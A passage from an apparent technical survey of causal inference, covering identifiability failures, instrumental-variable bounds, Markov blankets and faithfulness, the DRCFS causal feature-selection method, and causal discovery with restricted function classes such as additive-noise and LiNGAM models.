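If the algorithm fails, the effect is not identifiable, and there are two models with the same graph and the same data but different effects. If nobody had recorded who has a degree in the first job-training example, the original model, in which the chance of work is 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.4L, would still fit the data on A and Y. So would a model with the same enrolment rates in which the chance of work is 0.12 − 0.04A + 0.8L. Both models give a 72% chance of work for people who enrol and 28% for those who do not. But the course raises the chance of work by 20 percentage points in the first model and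 lowers it by 4 in the second.

Setting more variables can make an effect identifiable. Shpitser gives a graph in which the data determine the effect of setting two variables but not the effect of setting only one of them. This example refutes a graphical test published alongside an earlier version of the algorithm, but not the algorithm itself.

Overlap matters here too, because derivations often cancel a common factor, and P₁ · Q = P₂ · Q implies P₁ = P₂ only if Q is not zero, as *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) explains. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, give an example where overlap fails. X1 affects Y1 and X2 affects Y2, the two X's share a hidden cause, and so do the two Y's. The algorithm returns a formula for the effect of setting both X's. But in the two models they construct, X1 and X2 are always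 equal. The chance that Y1 and Y2 agree is 5/9 when both X's are 0 and 4/9 when both are 1. In one model this chance depends only on X1, and in the other only on X2. The models produce identical data, but if we set X1 to 0 and X2 to 1, the chance is 5/9 in the first and 4/9 in the second.

The formula determines which combinations of values have to occur. For one graph in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), the algorithm's answer can be relied on only if every combination of values for four of the variables has positive probability.

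### Bounds from an instrument

The standard example of the algorithm failing is a graph with an instrument. In the drug trial from the previous section, the instrument is the assignment Z, and a hidden cause affects both whether people take the drug (X) and whether they recover (Y). The algorithm can never remove X, because X affects Y and shares a hidden cause with it. The data still limit the possible values of the average effect. When X and Y are binary, data on those two variables alone always leave a range 100 percentage points wide, and an instrument can shrink that range.

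In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013, first published in 1994), Balke and Pearl use response functions to find the exact range. The unknowns are the shares of the 16 types of people described earlier, and each observed probability is a sum of some of these shares. For example, P(X=0, Y=0 | Z=0) is the total share of the four types who go without the drug when Z = 0 and have Y = 0 without it. The average effect is the share for whom the drug changes Y from 0 to 1, minus the share for whom it changes Y from 1 to 0.

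Standard software can find the smallest and largest effects that satisfy these equations by linear programming. Balke and Pearl also solve the linear programme algebraically. The lower bound is the largest of eight expressions in the observed probabilities, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others. *IV-ICL* (2026) explains that these bounds are called sharp because, for each endpoint, some model reproduces the data and has exactly that effect. Only further data or assumptions can narrow the range. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) shows that measured covariates sometimes narrow it considerably.

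In an invented example from Balke and Pearl, a company sends free samples of an antacid, PeptAid, to randomly chosen households, and researchers record who takes it and who develops an ulcer.

| | No sample sent | Sample sent |
|---|---|---|
| Did not take it, no ulcer | 32% | 2% |
| Did not take it, ulcer | 4% | 67% |
| Took it, no ulcer | 32% | 17% |
| Took it, ulcer | 32% | 14% |

Half of the people who took PeptAid developed ulcers, compared with 26% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful.

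If nobody took PeptAid, between 67% and 68% of people would have an ulcer. The lower bound holds because 67% of those sent a sample didn't take it and had an ulcer. The upper bound holds because 32% of those sent nothing didn't take it and had no ulcer.

If everybody took it, those who had an ulcer would come from three groups:

- people who take it when sent a sample and have an ulcer (14%);
- people who do not take it when sent a sample and have no ulcer (at most 2%);
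- people who do not take it when sent a sample and have an ulcer anyway. They would have an ulcer with or without the drug, so they must be among the 36% who have one when no sample arrives.

The total is at most 52% and, by a similar argument, at least 45%. The effect of PeptAid therefore lies between 45 − 68 = −23 and 52 − 67 = −15 points, and the linear programme confirms that both extremes are possible. On average the drug prevents ulcers, whatever the hidden causes are. One explanation for the raw figures is that people with stomach pain are more likely both to take an antacid and to develop an ulcer.

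The range is this narrow because the data barely satisfy the instrumental inequality, with 32% and 67% adding up to 99% against a limit of 100%. Real trials are usually less informative. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (Locher, Richardson and Stensrud, 2026) examines a trial that offered extra MRI scans to women with very dense breast tissue. Of the women invited, 41% did not have the scan. The estimated bounds on the scan's average effect on breast cancer incidence run from −0.45 to +40 percentage points. The effect could reach the upper bound only if every woman who declined the scan would have developed cancer had she been scanned.

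### Assumptions that give a single value

One option is to assume that the average effect of X on Y is the same at every value of the hidden cause. Changing Z then changes P(Y=1) by that effect times the change in P(X=1), so

effect = [P(Y=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1 | Z=0)] / [P(X=1 | Z=1) − P(X=1 | Z=0)].

A linear equation for Y with a constant coefficient on X gives the same kind of ratio. In the PeptAid data, sending a sample raises the ulcer rate by 45 points and lowers the share who take the drug by 33 points. The ratio is about −1.36, but no probability can fall by 136 points, so the assumption is false for these data, although the instrument passes its test.

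Another common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the assignment never moves two people's treatment in opposite directions. Under monotonicity, the ratio is the average effect among people whose treatment depends on the assignment. The PeptAid data also rule out this assumption. In the MRI trial it holds automatically, because women in the control group could not get the scan, and the estimated effect is −0.42 points among women who would accept an invitation. Estimating the average effect for all women in the trial would require a further assumption about those who would decline, such as that the scan would have the same average effect on them.

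Locher and colleagues suggest weaker assumptions that are still enough to determine whether a treatment helps. They also study a trial with 23,492 participants that offered the treatment group public health insurance and measured the effect on health care use.

| Trial | Added assumption about the people whose treatment did not depend on the offer | Range for the average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
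| MRI | None | −0.45 to 40 |
| MRI | The scan would raise their cancer risk by at most a fifth | −0.45 to −0.21 |
| Insurance | None | −29 to 42 |
| Insurance | Their unobserved outcomes differ from other people's by no more than their observed outcomes do | 14 to 22 |

The assumption about the scan is easy to accept, because the scan's average effect would be harmful only if it more than doubled the risk among women who declined it. The assumption about insurance is harder to accept, because people who turn down insurance may differ from those who accept it in how they would use it. Such analyses are rare. Locher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 300 instrument studies in leading journals, none of which reported bounds.

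## What can data from one setting reveal about the predictors of a target?

Now suppose the learner has no graph, but has enough data from one setting, in which nobody intervenes, to know the joint distribution exactly. The learner can then find the best possible predictor of the target, but needs further assumptions to find out which variables in that predictor are causes of the target.

### The best predictor in the running example

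Take the linear version of X1 → Y → X2 ← X3 again. A learner who sees X1, X2 and X3 has two separate sources of information about Y. The first is X1, which differs from Y only by the noise NY. The second is X2 − X3, which equals Y + N2 and therefore differs from Y only by N2. Both noise variables have variance 1 and they are independent, so the best guess is the average of the two:

Ŷ = (X1 + X2 − X3)/2.

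The error is (NY − N2)/2, which has variance 0.5, compared with 1 when X1 is the only predictor. X3 gets a weight of −1/2, although it neither causes Y nor correlates with Y. It helps only by correcting X2, because a high X2 is weaker evidence of a high Y when X3 is also high.

| Variables the learner uses | Error variance |
|---|---|
| None, or X3 alone | 2 |
| X1 alone, X2 alone, or X1 and X3 | 1 |
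| X1 and X2, or X2 and X3 | 0.67 |
| X1, X2 and X3 | 0.5 |

A learner cannot tell from these numbers that X1 is the cause of Y. X2, an effect of Y, predicts Y as well as X1 does, and once the learner has X2, adding X3 improves the prediction as much as adding X1.

### The Markov blanket

The Markov blanket of a target is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about it. The Markov factorisation shows where to look for it. To get the distribution of Y given everything else, we keep the factors that contain y. The other factors are the same for every value of y and cancel. This leaves

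p(y | all other variables) ∝ p(y | parents of Y) · the product of p(c | parents of c) over all children c of Y.

The expression contains only Y's parents, its children (the variables Y directly affects) and its children's other parents. In the running example, the expression is p(y | x1) · p(x2 | y, x3), so X1, X2 and X3 all belong to the blanket.

*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) illustrates the blanket with lung cancer. Smoking and genetics are parents, coughing and fatigue are children, and allergy is another parent of coughing. Knowing about a patient's allergy helps a doctor predict lung cancer only if the patient has a cough, which the allergy might explain instead. Yu and colleagues also compare methods that search for the blanket with older methods that rank variables by how much information they carry about the target. They find that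 both kinds look for the same set but use different shortcuts.

In principle, a learner can decide whether a variable belongs to the blanket with a single test, which checks whether the variable is independent of the target given all the other variables (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2019, *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection*).

### Faithfulness

The factorisation shows that the blanket contains no other variables, but it doesn't guarantee that every parent is in it. Consider a system in which X1 affects X2 both through Y and directly:

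Y = X1 + NY,  X2 = Y + X1 + N2,

where X1 and both noise variables are independent and normal with variance 1. The best predictor of Y is X2/2, and X1 adds nothing to it. X1 is the only direct cause of Y, yet the two are independent given X2. A high X1 makes a high Y more likely, but it also accounts for part of a high X2, and here the two influences on the guess cancel exactly. If the coefficient of X1 in the second equation were 0.9 instead of 1, X1 would have a weight of 0.05.

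Faithfulness is the assumption that the data have no independences beyond those the graph implies, which rules out such cancellations. Under this assumption, the target's Markov blanket is unique and contains all its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Conditioning on other variables never makes two neighbours in the graph independent, so the parents and children always stay informative about the target. The children's other parents stay informative because the learner conditions on the common child, which is a collider.

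Faithfulness also excludes the four-arrow version of the running example, in which X3 has an arrow into Y but a second path cancels its influence. The usual argument for the assumption is that such coincidences are rare. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites the result behind this argument, that for any fixed graph the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero. The argument is weaker for designed systems. A good thermostat turns up the heating as the weather gets colder, so the indoor temperature hardly depends on the outdoor temperature, even though the outdoor temperature affects it.

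### Which arrows around the target can be found?

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares the chains X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X for binary variables. We can picture X, Z and Y as three people passing along a yes-or-no message, where each recipient gets it wrong one time in ten. If the first message is a fair coin flip, their three versions have the same joint distribution whichever end the message started from. But if somebody makes X say "yes", Y says "yes" 82% of the time in the first chain and 50% in the second.

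Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs with all variables measured are Markov equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and the same colliders between variables with no arrow between them. So a learner can recover the running example in two steps, assuming faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

The learner first joins every pair of variables that no conditioning set makes independent, which gives X1 – Y – X2 – X3. It then looks for colliders. Y and X3 are independent but become dependent given X2. With a chain or fork through X2, they would be dependent but become independent given X2. So X2 must be a collider, and the arrows are Y → X2 ← X3.

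The learner has discovered that X2 is an effect of the target Y and that X3 is not a cause, but cannot tell whether X1, the actual cause, is a cause or an effect. If the arrow between X1 and Y were reversed to point from Y to X1, the graph would have the same joined pairs and the same collider. It would also fit the data equally well, because the equations for two normal variables can be written in either direction.

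More variables can settle the direction of the arrow between X1 and Y. If Y had a second direct cause, X4, independent of X1, then X1 and X4 would become dependent given Y, so both arrows would have to point into Y. A known cause of X1 that has no arrow to or from Y would also be enough. That cause would be dependent on Y but independent of Y given X1, so X1 could not be a collider between them, and the arrow would have to run from X1 to Y. Restricting the functions, for example to additive noise, can also orient arrows.

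### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues use a theorem to show how much a learner could conclude without assuming faithfulness or ruling out hidden causes. The theorem is about three layers of questions, which they take from Pearl. The first layer concerns what a learner observes, the second the results of interventions, and the third counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one for a given model if every model that agrees with that model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one.

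The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural models, no layer collapses. Bareinboim and colleagues make "almost all" precise by grouping models that agree on every counterfactual probability and representing each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where any layer collapses have total volume zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over that space has probability zero of being an exception.

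The exceptions all concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals. In one, X is a coin flip and Y = X. Experiments show that Y always takes the value given to X, so we know what Y would be for every individual under either value of X.

Observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions. If one measured variable affects another in the true model, a different model can produce the same joint distribution with no effects between the measured variables, because a single hidden variable determines them all. If no measured variable affects another in the true model, a different model can include such an effect and still produce the same joint distribution.

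Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such an invisible effect. Let U1 and U2 be hidden fair coin flips. Patients take a treatment when the flips agree, and they recover when U1 = 1. Patients with U1 = 0 and U2 = 1 would also recover if treated, but their flips disagree, so they never take it. Half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover, so the data show no association. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

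Both constructions need a hidden variable that affects several measured ones. If the noise is independent and every combination of values occurs, then finding that all the measured variables are independent of each other shows that none of them affects another. When variables are dependent, the data still don't determine the direction of causation, even with independent noise, as in the example of shoes and exercise. The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs assumptions beyond the data, such as a graph, but it doesn't rule out causal inference from observational data.

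Whether a set has "volume zero" depends on how one measures volume, but Ibeling and Icard prove a version of the result that doesn't depend on this choice. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests keeps the rate of false acceptance below a fixed bound at every sample size, and the probability of accepting the hypothesis when it is true approaches one as the sample grows. Dependence between two variables is verifiable, but independence is not, because every distribution in which the variables are independent has others arbitrarily close to it in which they are slightly dependent.

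Ibeling and Icard show that the cases where experiments determine all counterfactuals form a "meager" set, which is too small to contain any verifiable hypothesis. Experiments therefore cannot verify an assumption strong enough to derive counterfactuals from experimental results in general, even if a researcher can run every possible experiment without limit and knows the order in which the variables occur. A researcher who makes such an assumption has to defend it on other grounds.

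### When are the predictors direct causes?

Some learners know enough about the target to avoid the search for a graph. From here on, the features are all the measured variables other than the target. Two conditions allow a learner to read the useful predictors as direct causes:

- the target affects none of the features;
- the target's noise is independent of the features.

Under these conditions, Y has the same distribution whether we observe the features at certain values or set them to those values. This follows from rule 2 of do-calculus, because nothing connects the features to Y once we delete the arrows out of them. So if Xj helps to predict Y when the learner already has all the other features, changing Xj while holding the others fixed changes Y. A target's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its children and its children's other parents, so a target without children has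 only its direct causes in its blanket. These results hold whatever the shape of the function. "Direct" means direct relative to the measured features, so a cause that works through an unmeasured variable also counts.

Time order often guarantees the first condition. Yang and colleagues predict whether a hard disk will fail from earlier sensor readings, which the failure cannot have caused. Soleymani, Raj and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search*, give the example of predicting a physical trait from genes, which the trait does not change.

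The first condition fails in the running example. All three features help to predict Y, so a learner who wrongly assumes that Y affects none of them will count X2 and X3 as direct causes. Sometimes no method could do better, as with the pair of normal variables whose equations fit in both directions. In the running example, leaving out X2 solves the problem because X3 then no longer helps to predict Y. The learner would also have to leave out anything that X2 affects.

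The second condition fails when the target and a feature share a hidden cause. Let U be hidden, and let

X1 = X3 + U,  Y = U + NY,

with X3, U and NY independent. Neither feature affects Y. But X1 − X3 equals U, so the best predictor of Y is X1 − X3, and both features look like direct causes. The data are exactly those of a system in which Y really is produced by the equation Y = X1 − X3 + NY. The hidden cause affects only X1 and Y, yet it leads to a wrong conclusion about X3 as well. In the disk example, a worn bearing that no sensor records could raise the temperature readings and later cause the failure. Time order does not help with this condition, which makes it the harder of the two to defend.

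The features must also vary separately. If one feature records the temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, neither adds information once the other is known, so a learner who tests them one at a time will discard both. Soleymani and colleagues therefore require that no feature be an exact function of the others.

More data from the same setting will not include combinations of values that never occur there. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) consider a learner who knows the parents of every variable and how noise enters the equations. Even then, if some combinations of the parents' values never occur, several models fit the data equally well. They prove that, whatever the sample size, the learner's worst-case error under intervention is at least half the largest disagreement between any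 two of these models.

They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits in the pictures, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as colour-based labels did.

### Doubly robust causal feature selection

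Quinzan and colleagues turn these conditions into a method, DRCFS, which tests each feature in turn. They make three assumptions, which they call axioms:

- A: Y = f(direct causes of Y) + ε;
- B: ε is independent of all the features;
- C: Y has no direct effect on any feature.

The function f can have any shape. The features can affect one another in loops and share hidden causes, as long as those hidden causes do not affect Y. The method does not need faithfulness.

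Suppose an experimenter sets every feature and then changes only Xj. The resulting change in the mean of Y is the average controlled direct effect of Xj. Under axiom A it equals the change in f, so it is zero for all possible settings exactly when Xj is not a direct cause. Axioms B and C make seeing equivalent to setting, which allows the learner to replace the experiment with a quantity that depends only on the observed distribution:

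χj = E[(E[Y | all features] − E[Y | all features except Xj])²].

This is the average squared change in the best guess for Y when the learner loses access to Xj. It also equals the resulting increase in the error variance, so we can get the values for the running example from the table of error variances.

| Feature | χ with X1, X2 and X3 as features | χ with only X1 and X3 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.17 | 1 |
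| X2 | 0.50 | – |
| X3 | 0.17 | 0 |

The first column violates axiom C, and the effect X2 gets the highest score. The second column satisfies all three axioms, and only the true cause has a score above zero.

To estimate χj, Quinzan and colleagues write it as a difference between two averages:

χj = E[Y · g(all features)] − E[Y · h(all features except Xj)],

where g and h are the two conditional means of Y. The algorithm then runs as follows:

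1. Split the data into several parts. For each part, learn g from the remaining parts.
2. Estimate the first average on the part that the learner held back.
3. Remove Xj, learn h in the same way and estimate the second average.
4. Compare the two estimates with a paired t-test, and select Xj if they differ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every feature, with a correction for the number of tests.

The number of regressions grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas a search through all subsets of features would grow exponentially.

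"Doubly robust" describes how the algorithm estimates each average. Plugging in an estimate ĝ alone would carry its error into the result, so the algorithm also learns a second function, α̂, and averages Y·ĝ + α̂·(Y − ĝ). The bias is the average product of the errors in ĝ and α̂, with the sign reversed. If each error is around 0.1, the bias is at most around 0.01.

In this problem the ideal α is the conditional mean of Y, which ĝ also estimates. If a learner uses one estimate for both, the expression becomes Y² − (Y − ĝ)², and the method just checks whether predictions on held-back data get worse without Xj. When Xj is not a cause, g and h are the same function, so the difference between the two estimates is entirely estimation error. The usual justification for a t-test does not cover that case, so the stated rate of false selections may not hold.

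### How well does it work?

Quinzan and colleagues first tested DRCFS on random graphs with linear and strongly nonlinear equations, using random forests to learn the conditional means and averaging over 50 simulations per case. The accuracy of DRCFS stayed stable as the graphs grew, while that of more than a dozen competing methods fell. But in one set of simulations, where the nonlinear terms added up to nearly a straight line, DRCFS did worse than CORTH, an earlier method by Soleymani and colleagues that assumes linear effects on Y.

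The second test used 625 real observations of 25 groups of microorganisms on the leaves of wild thale cress. The researchers computed an artificial target as a function of ten randomly chosen groups. Over 30 repetitions, DRCFS found most of the ten causes when the function was linear and fewer when it was nonlinear, and it selected few groups that were not causes.

The third test used data from four published networks, which describe a tutoring system (ANDES), air pollution and health (MEHRA), patient monitoring (ALARM) and plant genes (ARTH150). Quinzan and colleagues report that DRCFS missed no direct causes and selected very few other variables. We can calculate the number of wrong decisions from the accuracies they give.

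| Network | Accuracy | Wrong decisions | Most direct causes the target could have | Accuracy of selecting nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDES | 0.973 | 6 of 222 | 6 | at least 0.973 |
| MEHRA | 0.74 | 6 of 23 | 13 | at least 0.43 |
| ALARM | 0.833 | 6 of 36 | 4 | at least 0.889 |
| ARTH150 | 0.915 | 9 of 106 | 6 | at least 0.943 |

In three of the four networks, selecting no variables would have been at least as accurate as using DRCFS, because so few variables are causes. DRCFS missed no causes, so all its errors were false selections. In ALARM, it selected six variables that are not direct causes and at most four that are. It is therefore better at narrowing down a long list of candidates than at identifying which of them are causes.

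### Causes that leave the mean unchanged

The quantity χj depends only on means. Suppose that Y = Xj·ε, where ε has mean zero and is independent of the features. Xj is then the only direct cause of Y, and raising it from 1 to 3 triples the standard deviation of Y. But the mean of Y is zero whatever the value of Xj, so χj is zero and the method discards Xj.

This does not contradict the theorem of Quinzan and colleagues, because axiom A requires additive noise, which excludes the equation. But a nonparametric structural equation model permits it. Such effects matter in practice. For example, a drug that helps half of its patients as much as it harms the other half has no effect on the mean.

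One fix is to run the same test on Y², whose mean given the features is Xj²·E[ε²] and so varies with Xj. To detect every change in the distribution, a learner could run the test on whether Y lies below t, for every threshold t. This amounts to a full test of conditional independence, which is much harder with limited data. For a target with two values, the mean determines the whole distribution, so χj detects any such change even without axiom A.

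### What later work found

*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) extends the approach to time series and proves that the method finds the direct causes given enough data, even with feedback loops or hidden confounding. Time series suit the approach because an effect cannot precede its cause.

*Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) combined CORTH, which assumes that none of the features are effects of the target, with a method that compares data from several settings. The combination did worse than the second method alone, probably because some targets in the simulations had effects among the features.

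*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) examined quarterly data on companies, for which experts had drawn a causal graph. It tested the idea behind DRCFS, that conditioning on the right variables separates direct causes from other predictors, but did not evaluate DRCFS itself. The researchers conditioned on the parents given in the experts' graph, so their tests did not have to find the right variables. Of the associations they had detected between variables with no direct link in the graph, 64% to 83% remained after conditioning, depending on how the researchers prepared the data.

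In one version of the data, a randomly chosen direct pair scored higher than a randomly chosen other pair 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conditioning on the parents barely changed this figure. The researchers attribute the difficulty partly to a lack of statistical power and partly to companies taking several actions in the same quarter, which makes the actions hard to separate. Disagreement among the experts suggests that only about 6 to 13 of the 148 surviving associations are really direct.

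## What is gained by restricting the functions?

In the running example, a learner with data from one setting can find that X1 and Y are linked, but not which causes the other, because with unrestricted functions an equation with independent noise exists in both directions. If the learner allows only certain kinds of equation, usually only one direction fits.

### How a restriction creates an asymmetry

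Suppose the equation is still Y = X1 + NY, but X1 and NY are uniform between −1 and 1 instead of normal. Suppose also that the learner allows only additive noise models, in which the effect is some function of the cause plus independent noise.

In the true causal direction, from X1 to Y, subtracting X1 from Y leaves the residual NY. This residual is uniform between −1 and 1 for every value of X1, so it is independent of the cause.

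The opposite direction requires an equation X1 = g(Y) + M, with M independent of Y. Then g must be the mean of X1 given Y (up to a constant), which here is Y/2.

| Value of Y | Possible values of X1 | Residual X1 − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

This residual is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it, because its spread shrinks as Y moves away from zero. No additive noise model therefore fits in the direction from Y to X1, so the learner selects X1 as the cause.

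If X1 and NY are normal, the asymmetry disappears. The reverse residual, (X1 − NY)/2, is again uncorrelated with Y, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent.

Even in the uniform case, the data alone do not determine the causal direction. The equation X1 = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2)·M, with M uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y, reproduces the data exactly. The learner rejects this equation only because it multiplies the noise M by a factor that depends on Y.

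### Linear equations with non-normal noise

For linear equations, the exception is the normal case. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) shows that if Y = aX + N, with a not zero and N independent of X, then a linear equation with independent noise also exists from Y to X exactly when X and N are both normal. Shimizu and colleagues had proved in 2006 that if every equation in a graph is linear with non-zero coefficients, and the noise variables are independent and non-normal, the joint distribution determines the whole graph. They called this the linear non-Gaussian (that is, non-normal) acyclic model, or LiNGAM.

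*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) connects this theorem to independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals. In the example, X1 = N1 and Y = N1 + NY, so the measured variables are mixtures of two independent noise variables. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than its parts, so the method recovers the noise variables, up to their scale and order, by searching for the weighted combinations of X1 and Y that are furthest from normal. The recovered weights show that one noise variable enters both X1 and Y while the other enters only Y, so X1 must come first in the causal order. With normal noise, many different pairs of independent variables can be mixed to give the same data, so the data can't identify the right pair.

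Linear equations with normal noise can still determine the graph if the learner makes a further assumption. Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that it is enough for all the noise variables to have the same variance. The linear running example meets this condition: for X1 and Y, the noise variances are 1 and 1 in the true direction and 2 and 0.5 in the reverse. Recording Y in units twice as large halves its values, and the variances become 1 and 0.25 in the true direction and 0.5 and 0.5 in the reverse. A learner that looks for equal variances then picks the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues note this sensitivity to scale, which makes the assumption hard to defend unless the variables share a natural unit.

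### Nonlinear additive noise models

In the nonlinear additive noise model, Y = f(X) + N, the causal direction is often easier to find because f is a curve. Let Y = X² + N, with X normal around zero. For any value of Y, positive and negative values of X are equally likely, so the best guess of X is always 0. The residual from predicting X from Y is then X itself, which depends on Y.

Hoyer and colleagues proved in 2009 that a reverse form exists only in special cases. Suppose that all the densities are smooth and positive. Let ξ be the logarithm of the density of X, and ν the logarithm of the density of N. The logarithm of the joint density is then

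L(x, y) = ξ(x) + ν(y − f(x)).

If a reverse model X = g(Y) + M also holds, the same function can be written as

L(x, y) = η(y) + μ(x − g(y)),

where η and μ are the log densities of Y and M. In this second form, the second derivative of L in x is μ″(x − g(y)), and the mixed derivative in x and y is −g′(y)·μ″(x − g(y)). Their ratio is −1/g′(y), which does not contain x.

The ratio has to be free of x in the first form too, where it equals

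(ξ″ + ν″·f′² − ν′·f″) / (−ν″·f′).

In the linear normal example, ξ″ and ν″ are both −1, f′ is 1 and f″ is 0. The ratio is −2 everywhere, so g′ = 1/2, which matches the reverse equation with mean Y/2.

For other choices, the ratio usually varies with x. Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives a differential equation for ξ. Once we fix the curve, the noise distribution and one suitable value of y, the value, slope and second derivative of ξ at a single point determine the solution. The distributions of X that allow a reverse model therefore lie in a space of at most three dimensions, within the infinite-dimensional space of all continuous distributions. Peters and colleagues use this as one precise meaning of "rare".

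In 2009, Zhang and Hyvärinen showed that, under mild conditions, the exceptions where the model fits in both directions fall into five classes. One is the linear normal case. The other four require particular combinations of function, cause distribution and noise distribution, with densities built from exponential functions. In all five, the function either always rises or always falls, so a relation that rises and then falls fits in only one direction. If the noise is normal, the model can fit in both directions only if the function is linear.

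A linear normal relation can still hide inside a larger nonlinear system. Peters and colleagues give the example

X1 = N1,  X2 = f2(X1) + N2,  X3 = f3(X1) + a·X2 + N3,

where N1 is uniform and the other two noise variables are normal. Among units with the same X1, the relation between X2 and X3 is linear with normal noise, so the arrow between them can be reversed. For more than two variables, the theorem therefore applies the two-variable condition within such groups. Normal noise is enough if every function is smooth and nonlinear in each direct cause. The theorem does not need faithfulness, only that every listed cause makes a difference, so two paths that happen to cancel no longer mislead the learner.

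These results suggest an algorithm, which Peters and colleagues call RESIT:

1. Regress each variable on all the others and measure how strongly its residual depends on them.
2. Put the variable with the least dependent residual last in the causal order, and set it aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining variables until the order is complete.
4. Remove each arrow that the residuals do not need in order to stay independent.

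With suitably nonlinear equations, the first variable that RESIT set aside in the running example could only be X2, which has no effects.

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, extend the idea to discrete variables and again find that a reverse model rarely exists. For a variable with finitely many values, addition can wrap around as on a clock. The shoe example still does not fit, because wrapped addition would require owners and non-owners to depart from their group's rule equally often, but 20% of owners fail to exercise and 40% of non-owners exercise. The opposite direction fails in the same way, so the method gives no answer.

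### Post-nonlinear models

The post-nonlinear model allows a further distortion:

Y = g(f(X) + N), with g invertible.

The function g could describe a sensor that compresses high readings. The model also covers some multiplicative noise. If X and N are positive and Y = X·N, then log Y = log X + log N, which has the required form with g as the exponential function. To test a direction, the learner must estimate f and g and check whether g⁻¹(Y) − f(X) is independent of X.

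Zhang and Hyvärinen proved that the causal direction in post-nonlinear models is identifiable apart from rare exceptions, the most important being linear functions with normal noise. Peters and colleagues point out that these models are harder to fit than additive noise models. A related class, the location-scale model Y = m(X) + s(X)·N, lets the spread of the noise vary with the cause. Several groups have proved that the causal direction in this class is identifiable under suitable conditions.

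### Restricting only the target's equation

A learner who wants only the direct causes of Y does not have to restrict every equation. *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery* (Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin, 2023) restricts the equation for Y to a class of functions, F, and leaves the other variables almost free. The candidate causes can share hidden causes with one another, provided that no hidden variable affects both Y and one of its direct causes. The noise in Y must be independent of Y's direct causes and computable from Y and those causes.

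A non-empty set S of candidates is F-plausible, meaning that it could be the set of direct causes, if some function in F depends on every member of S and implies noise that is independent of S. The F-identifiable causes are the variables in every F-plausible set.

If the method's assumptions hold and Y has at least one direct cause, the true direct causes form a plausible set, so with unlimited data every variable in the intersection of the plausible sets is a direct cause. The method can still miss some direct causes. Enlarging F can only add plausible sets, which can leave fewer identifiable causes.

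Consider the chain X1 → Y → X2, where F is the class of additive noise models. If X2 is a nonlinear function of Y plus normal noise, {X2} is typically not plausible, and the method identifies X1. If all the functions are linear and all the noise is normal, {X1} and {X2} are both plausible and their intersection is empty.

The method can also miss a cause when Y has several. Suppose that Y = X1 + X4 + N, with all three terms independent. The learner can treat X4 + N as noise, so {X1} is plausible. {X4} is plausible for the same reason, so the intersection of the plausible sets is again empty. If instead Y = X1·X4 + N, subtracting a function of X1 leaves a residual whose spread grows with the size of X1, so {X1} is not plausible. Neither is {X4}, and the method can recover both causes.

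Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin prove the general rule for additive noise and independent direct causes, under a further condition on the function. A smaller set S of the direct causes is plausible exactly when the function splits into one part that depends on S and another that depends on the remaining causes. If all the equations are linear, the method can identify at most one direct cause. Quinzan and colleagues' test would find both causes in Y = X1 + X4 + N, because it assumes that Y has no effects among the candidates. Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin drop that assumption, so their method needs a more complicated equation to find both.

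Restricting the functions can help when Y has hidden causes. Suppose a hidden U affects both X1 and Y, while X4 is independent of U and X1. If Y is the sum of a part that depends on U and X1, a part that depends on X4, and noise, the learner can treat everything except X4's part as noise. {X4} is then plausible, so the method cannot wrongly name any other variable as a cause. This would no longer hold if U and X4 interacted in their effect on Y.

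### How the target-centred method performs

Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin apply the definition to a sample with an algorithm called ISD. For every subset of candidates, ISD fits a function, tests whether the residual is independent of the subset, and tests whether each member contributes. If the class specifies a noise distribution, it also tests whether the residual follows that distribution. It then returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If each test has an error rate of at most α, the probability of returning a false cause is at most about 3α. A second algorithm scores the subsets on the same criteria and returns the best one, but without that guarantee.

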